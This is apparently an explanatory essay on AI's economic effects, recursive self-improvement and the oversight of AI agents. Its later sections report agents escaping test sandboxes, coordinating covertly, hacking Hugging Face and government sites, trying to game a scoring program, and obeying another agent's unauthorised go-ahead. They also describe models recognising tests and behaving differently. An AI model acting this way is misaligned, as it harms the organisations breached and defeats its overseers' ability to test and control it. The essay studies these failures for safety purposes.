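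Steady automation can therefore lead to explosive or steady growth, depending on whether human tasks run out or only dwindle. In a real economy, something else would become scarce before output became infinite. Conversable Economist notes that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to change.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American history to estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear. They needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade, which no official statistics record. For this measurement, which they call "heroic", they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time.

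By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti calculated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

They also estimated that if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain. This result fits the weak-link model well, since improving machines that do the same tasks soon stops helping much.

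But the estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation was half what it reported, the machines' minimum lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The evidence for a low elasticity is stronger. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing is a poor substitute for everything else a business does. Jones and Tonetti chose an elasticity of 0.3.

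They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

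Each scenario has three possible endings. In the first, machines can eventually do every task. In the second, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the third, 3% of tasks stay human permanently. Under the historical pattern, all three endings look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures in 2090 whether an explosion in growth was coming.

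If 5% of tasks stay human and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited amounts of the other 95% would make output about 3.6 times as large. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. So whether the same technology leads to explosive growth or near-stagnation could depend on whether the last few tasks are automated.

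The exact dates deserve little weight. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have kept changing. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones put growth in the fast scenario at 13% by 2040, compared with almost 10% in the March draft.

### Could the weak links go sooner?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model leaves out most of what AI optimists care about. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas inventors can earn the most by working on whatever is slowing everything else down. It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. It also uses past data to set how hard new ideas are to find, though AI may make research easier. Coey admits that suggesting additions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

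Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots that can do most kinds of physical work should arrive around 2030. After that, the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy, and the scarcity of human labour would hardly matter. The main evidence is METR's measurements showing rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, a trend the blogger expects to carry over to physical tasks.

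That is a big assumption. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, and AI's success at programming is little evidence that it could do either. Driving is a better guide to physical work, and companies needed more than two decades to automate it even in limited areas. But the blogger is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether general-purpose AI has broken the old pattern.

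The critics give good reasons to expect the human tasks to be automated faster than in the historical scenario. But the weak links remain, and even a very fast inventor has to solve the last problem before it stops limiting the economy.

### Pay can rise until it collapses

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. He expects Uber drivers to do worse because AI can take over their whole job.

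Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb develop this idea in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

A small example shows how this can affect pay. A job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the hours a worker spends on it, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together. A worker with an eight-hour day spends two hours on each task and produces something worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Suppose a machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2. If it does three of them, the worker can spend all eight hours on the fourth, and the output is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64. The machine alone would produce 16, so the worker adds 48.

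| Quality of the machine's work | Value if the machine does everything | Value if the worker does one task | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 1,728 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,401 | 2,744 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The last column shows the most an employer would pay the worker. That amount rises for most of the machine's improvement, peaks when the machine reaches a quality of 6, and falls to zero when it reaches 8. A union that looked only at its members' pay would have no reason to worry until very late.

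Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found a similar pattern for whole economies in their 2024 paper *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also start falling earlier if automation frees workers faster than firms build the equipment that would make them useful in other tasks.

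After that point, a person's wage depends on what it costs to run a machine that does the same work. This is the main result of Pascual Restrepo's model of work after AGI, summarised in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025). If the computing power to replace an accountant costs $5 an hour, no firm will pay a human accountant $6. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages needn't be low, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good living, but most of the new income would go to the owners of the computers.

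Bara objects that physical work is much harder to automate than mental work. In his numerical example, machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, so labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero. The drops are sudden because he includes only two kinds of task and assumes each is automated all at once. His estimates of the computing power needed are also rough, and the example replaces only about half a million full-time workers. The long gap between the two drops is more plausible than the dates.

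Jones and Tonetti find an even starker contrast. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, machines become so abundant that their owners' share of income eventually falls to zero, and workers receive everything. If machines can do those tasks as well, the owners' share rises to 100%. In a San Francisco Fed talk, published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones cited the falling income share of computers as a reason to doubt that labour's share must go to zero. Human work might stay scarce as machines become abundant, and scarce things command high prices.

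This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model treats all workers as interchangeable. Most people could lose their bargaining power long before workers as a group did. If the last human tasks were surgery and electrical repair, surgeons and electricians could become very rich while most other people had no work that anyone would pay for. Only those specialists could achieve much by striking, and a few thousand of them could stop the economy.

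Average pay could hide a fall in workers' total income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that as an economy approaches full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, even while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. They also consider workers' savings, which give workers influence by helping to pay for new machines. An economy that automates too quickly could therefore cut off some of its own funding. But once the income from machines is enough to pay for more machines, investors no longer need those savings. This result is theoretical and gives no dates, but it adds another way people could lose the leverage that the gradual disempowerment argument is about.

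### Would firms automate all at once?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the economic effects of AI could arrive suddenly because of how firms adopt it. Today's systems take a lot of work to fit into a business, but he expected later ones to behave like a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company, learn how it operates and use the same software and messaging tools as human colleagues. Firms might not reorganise around weaker systems if the drop-in worker would arrive before they finished. They would then go from using AI very little to using it for whole jobs.

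Gans and Goldfarb give another reason for sudden adoption. Because tasks depend on each other, automating one changes how much a firm gains by automating the next. A firm may therefore gain little from automating any single task but a lot from automating several together, so it waits and then automates them all at once, even if the machines have improved gradually.

Costs, however, often discourage full automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of making AI more accurate with the wages it would save in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. Reaching good accuracy is often cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more. For many tasks, the cheapest choice is to have AI do part of the work and pay a person to do the rest. People would therefore keep doing some of the work even when full automation was technically possible.

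Li and colleagues tested their model on 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products, and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate the work had to be. If a single firm developed its own system, automation would save money on work that accounts for only about 11% of the wages paid for such tasks. If every firm in the economy shared one system, they would split the development cost, so automation would save money on far more tasks and would usually cover most of each one. General-purpose AI is this kind of shared system. The finding that partial automation is often cheapest therefore applies best to specialised tools, and applies less as one model becomes able to do more jobs.

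Tests of realistic work suggest that the missing parts of a job matter a great deal. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, in which experts compared AI's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The best model's work was as good or better in just under half of cases. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. The best agent finished only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. AI has improved a lot since, so neither figure describes current systems. GDPval mostly consisted of single, well-explained tasks, while a freelance project fails if any part of it is unusable. This difference helps explain why models of the same generation did so much better on GDPval.

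A system that was almost good enough to be a drop-in worker might therefore earn very little as one. Its success at whole projects could rise quickly once its last few weaknesses were fixed, as in the earlier example of the 100-step job. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that whole jobs could become automatable quite suddenly. It is weaker evidence about how soon managers would trust an agent with their accounts.

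Employment figures are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. One explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but not yet experience.

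Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, so these explanations probably don't account for all of it. In 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations among all American workers was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Both findings can be true, since beginners in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither shows whether the last tasks will be automated suddenly, because firms are still automating the early ones.

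### Harm needs only one link

Jones concludes that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay its benefits. People have to strengthen nearly all the links before output rises much, but someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one. For example, an AI system that was superhuman at software engineering might add little to national income, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

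The formula for an elasticity of one half shows how lopsided this is. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2%. Now suppose that an attack disables nine-tenths of all software. The amount done falls to 0.1, so:

1 ÷ output = 0.98 + (0.02 ÷ 0.1) = 1.18

Output falls by 15%. If the attack disables 99% of software, the sum is 2.98 and output falls by two-thirds.

Real firms would do better than this if they could restore their systems within days or go back to paper. But replacing something overnight is much harder than replacing it over several years, so the elasticity during an emergency could be well below one half. Backups help only if they don't fail from the same cause. Challenger's booster had a backup O-ring, but it failed on the same cold morning as the first.

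Growth could stay near 2% for decades, as in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, while AI became able to break things that everyone depends on. Jones thinks governments should use the years before the large benefits arrive to prepare, and roughly calculates how much they should spend. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, it would justify spending about 5% of national output every year. This calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk, and Jones acknowledges that it leaves out how effective the spending would be.

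## Does AI that does AI research create a break?

Weak links limit how much a better machine adds to the economy, but AI research is unusual because the better AI it produces can improve the next round of research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is the main argument for an explosive aftermath, in which ability rises rapidly soon after AGI appears.

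### Why driving doesn't speed itself up

An AI system that programs and runs experiments does part of its engineers' job, so each improvement to it speeds up the work on its successor. Waymo's cars also contribute to their own improvement, because engineers learn from what happens on the road, but a car that drives better doesn't help those engineers write software faster.

Such a system needn't be general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow abilities. A specialist in software and AI experiments could keep it going even if it couldn't run a payroll, and so could a group of Drexler's separate services. The "aftermath" might therefore begin before AGI.

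Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow speed-up is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would occur mainly in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and might hardly affect nursing or management. It could still be dangerous, because computers can also check whether a hacking attempt has worked.

### A model of the loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so suppose research effort grows in proportion to A. Whether progress speeds up then depends on two numbers.

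The first, λ, is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes research about 52% faster (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The second, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes the same effort about 29% less productive. Putting the two together:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

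| Return to effort (λ) | Rate at which ideas get harder (β) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.07 times | 22 months | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 times | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good. In the third and fourth rows, progress keeps accelerating, and in theory A becomes infinite after a finite time. But in the third row that takes about 15 years, and the first few years would be hard to distinguish from the second row. Only the fourth row looks like an explosion, so a sudden change requires λ to be well above β.

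*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" for AI progress, like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above one, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The paper finds that the number could rise above one at any level of AI ability, and before anyone noticed faster progress. Progress can also be rapid without the number rising above one. A company therefore can't tell from the speed of its progress alone whether its improvements are compounding in this way.

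### Researchers without enough chips

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and experiments, and the company can't get more chips for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only about 41%, because effort grows with the square root of A:

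growth rate of A ∝ A^(0.5λ − β)

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the shortage of chips lowers the exponent from 0.1 to −0.2. Progress then slows instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 15% longer than the last.

The effect would be larger if AI research needed researchers and experiments in closer to fixed proportions, as cars need wheels. Economists have tried to measure how well one can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive. AI researchers might choose their experiments better or run them on small models. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that past improvements in AI software have helped large models more than small ones, so a good idea may be of little use until a company has the chips to apply it at full scale.

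Revenue from better AI could also pay for more chips. This second loop is already operating, but it is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How big a burst?

Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff speeds had AI learning to do most human jobs within about three years, has also studied this loop at the research group Forethought. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion" even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. In a later paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of squeezing in more than ten.

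Past progress gives some support to this view. When A grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly make up for the harder ideas, which means that:

λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI software has become three times as efficient each year, while the staff and chips used for research have also roughly tripled. That makes the ratio about 1, the line between speeding up and slowing down. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2. We can't yet tell from the data which side of the line AI is on, even before allowing for a shortage of chips.

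### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against a more extreme prediction, that self-improving AI will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. In a model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks this unusual claim needs far stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

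He also gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and automating research doesn't make the remaining ones easier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. A program's slowest part limits its overall speed. Chips face physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. And exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

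These are good reasons to doubt that AI would improve without limit, but weaker reasons to doubt a burst worth three or even ten years of progress. Thorstad himself accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know.

His example of computer chips also shows that progress can speed up even when ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while each unit of research effort became 18 times less productive. The industry kept up the pace by increasing its effort about 18-fold, or roughly four doublings, so λ ÷ β is about 5. If better chips had supplied the extra research effort themselves, progress would have accelerated despite the harder ideas, but the industry still needed human engineers and new factories. Bottlenecks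 are therefore a more serious objection to an explosion than the difficulty of finding ideas.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop with Epoch's index of AI ability. On past data, making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself once that 1% improvement in software leads to at least 1% more research effort:

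effort needed per index point = 1% ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15%

They then estimated how much research effort a point actually adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were saying that AI made them about four times as productive:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is a gain of 9% per point, about three-fifths of the 15% needed for the loop to sustain an acceleration. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

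The estimate is rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of research, so the true gain may be well below 9%. But the estimate is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added more than the first. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

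Progress could also speed up and then stall if AI is good at improving only some of the steps in training a model and the other steps limit further progress.

### What Anthropic's records show

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a first measure of how much of the company's research AI does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works without any human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Level 4 work rose from under 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none reached level 5.

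Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admits this kind of self-assessment is a problem, as is the lack of a standard method. The reported rise is large enough that the share probably did increase, but the 26% may not be exact.

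If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), so a 26% share doesn't mean research is 26% faster. According to The Decoder, the time people need to review code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, though METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is not quite a doubling.

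Employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its use of a staff survey. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked how much research might speed up before AI could do all of it. The later evidence supports that criticism, since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while Claude worked mainly as an assistant.

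Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended removing much of the evidence from METR's report, saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about material that, as METR acknowledges, often had several plausible interpretations.

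Progress can double in speed without becoming explosive. If AI's help stayed at its present level, progress would remain faster than before for a time and then slow as ideas got harder to find. For progress to become explosive, each new model would have to add enough speed to more than offset that slowdown, without more staff or chips. One year of faster progress can't show whether that will happen. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this either.

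### Can AI do original research?

AI has become very good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a system receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the test can measure 15 months later.

Original research is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's two write-ups and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

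The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both used less than half of their credit. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

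Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The researchers included Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to be a normal technology. Newer models have also appeared since. The test still deserves more weight than a few AI-written papers passing ordinary review, because developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Ordinary review is also inconsistent. When one conference repeated its review process, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

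But AI may not need to write good papers to speed up its own development. Much of that work consists of making something measurable faster or cheaper, and Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents did this better than people. AI's judgement may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which an early version of Claude Mythos made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. If such improvements are enough to keep AI advancing, AI could increasingly speed up its own development before it has an original idea. If progress depends on occasional new approaches, people will limit its pace for longer.

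### Fewer people checking more work

Automated research can make AI harder to supervise even without an intelligence explosion. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks and sent only about 50 of them to people.

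People therefore saw about one flagged record in 2,000. The rest may have been harmless, and nobody could have read them all. But people then depend on AI to decide what they look at while other AI systems build its successor. If research doubled and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, the reviewers would see about one in 4,000.

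## Do safety methods carry over, and do failures give warning?

Anthropic's automatic monitors do part of the job that remote staff do for Waymo. Robotaxi companies also rely on limited operating areas, long test records, gradual expansion and crash reports. In 2026, agents from several companies got into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter, which made it much clearer how well such methods work for general agents.

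### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and didn't plan to release.

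Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task in the test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents took part in the attack.

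The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

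Most of the agents already had the right answers when they attacked. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and days of hacking added nothing to their scores. Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have encouraged this persistence. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

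### Other agents outside their assignments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

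Some agents overstepped during much more ordinary work. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes OpenAI agents that searched federal websites over the summer. On the Department of Education's site, they found keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. In another case, agents went beyond their instructions by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The research group Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

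Other cases may be more serious. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the July attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. No court has yet tested that claim.

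### What changes when the driver is a general agent

| Practice | Why it works for a robotaxi | How a general agent may differ | What developers have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | A car can go only where it can drive | An agent may get out of the software that confines it | Training without live internet access |
| Statistical testing | A car drives the same way during a test | An agent may recognise the test | Checks on reasoning as well as results |
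| Human fallback | A car can stop and ask for help | An agent may carry on, too fast for people to follow | AI monitors and a central way to stop agents |
| Staged release | Early trials put few people at risk | An agent may do harm before release | Safety reviews during training |
| Incident reporting | Crashes are visible and limited in size | One hidden failure could outweigh all the others | Outside investigators inside the company |

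### Keeping an agent inside its domain

Both software and physical obstacles limit where a robotaxi can drive. The car can't cross a river without a bridge, whatever its software does. An agent's domain consists almost entirely of software, so the better the agent is at exploiting software vulnerabilities, the skill ExploitGym measures, the less its developers can trust the barriers around it.

OpenAI has responded by training its most advanced models without live internet access. It now also requires its limits to withstand sustained, sophisticated attempts by an agent to break them, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It has tested these limits by having other agents attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI kept a few connections to services for purposes such as recording results. Its testing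 agents found flaws in almost all of these services. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened its network restrictions.

This approach works best during training, when a company can do without some of a model's usefulness. A customer who wants an agent to book travel or repair a website has to give it internet access, and can't list every acceptable action in advance because the tasks are open-ended. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model's own good behaviour has to play a larger part as its access grows.

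### Testing a system that may recognise the test

The calculation of how many miles would prove a car safe assumed that the car behaves the same way whether or not it is on trial. Suppose instead that an agent does something forbidden in a share F of real jobs, but recognises a share q of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then:

rate seen in tests = (1 − q) × F

clean tests needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ ((1 − q) × F)

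The number of clean tests needed to show that F is at most 1 in 1,000 depends heavily on how often the agent recognises that it is being tested.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | What a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | It never happens | No number is enough |

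Testers who don't know q can't tell which row they are in, and running more tests of the same kind won't tell them.

In 2025, models could already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 83%, and people scored 92%.

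Recognising a test also affects how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against deceiving people. Covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and experiments showed that believing this made them less likely to break rules covertly, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. The same year, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

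In the July attack, OpenAI's agents recognised that they were being tested and behaved worse because they were trying to satisfy the scoring program. A model that expects a test of honesty may behave unusually well, while one that expects a test of hacking may ignore limits it would normally respect. An agent may also mistake a real company for part of an exercise.

Test results are still useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. An agent that recognises tests would probably try to look better than it is, so a rate that high is good evidence of a problem, though a rate of zero would be much harder to interpret.

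Developers can also read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which may reveal a plan to cheat even if the final answer looks fine. OpenAI notes that this works less well if the model leaves out its intentions. The company also wants to support each major training run with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as companies do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in these industries, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

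### Getting a person to step in

Stopping should be easier for an agent than for a car, since a paused program doesn't block traffic. But in July the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that some of them tried riskier ways to finish a task the longer they reasoned about it. The company is now training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible.

An agent that does ask for permission may get it from the wrong source, whereas a Waymo that asks for help reaches a Waymo employee. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated it as authorisation. OpenAI has had to start teaching its agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

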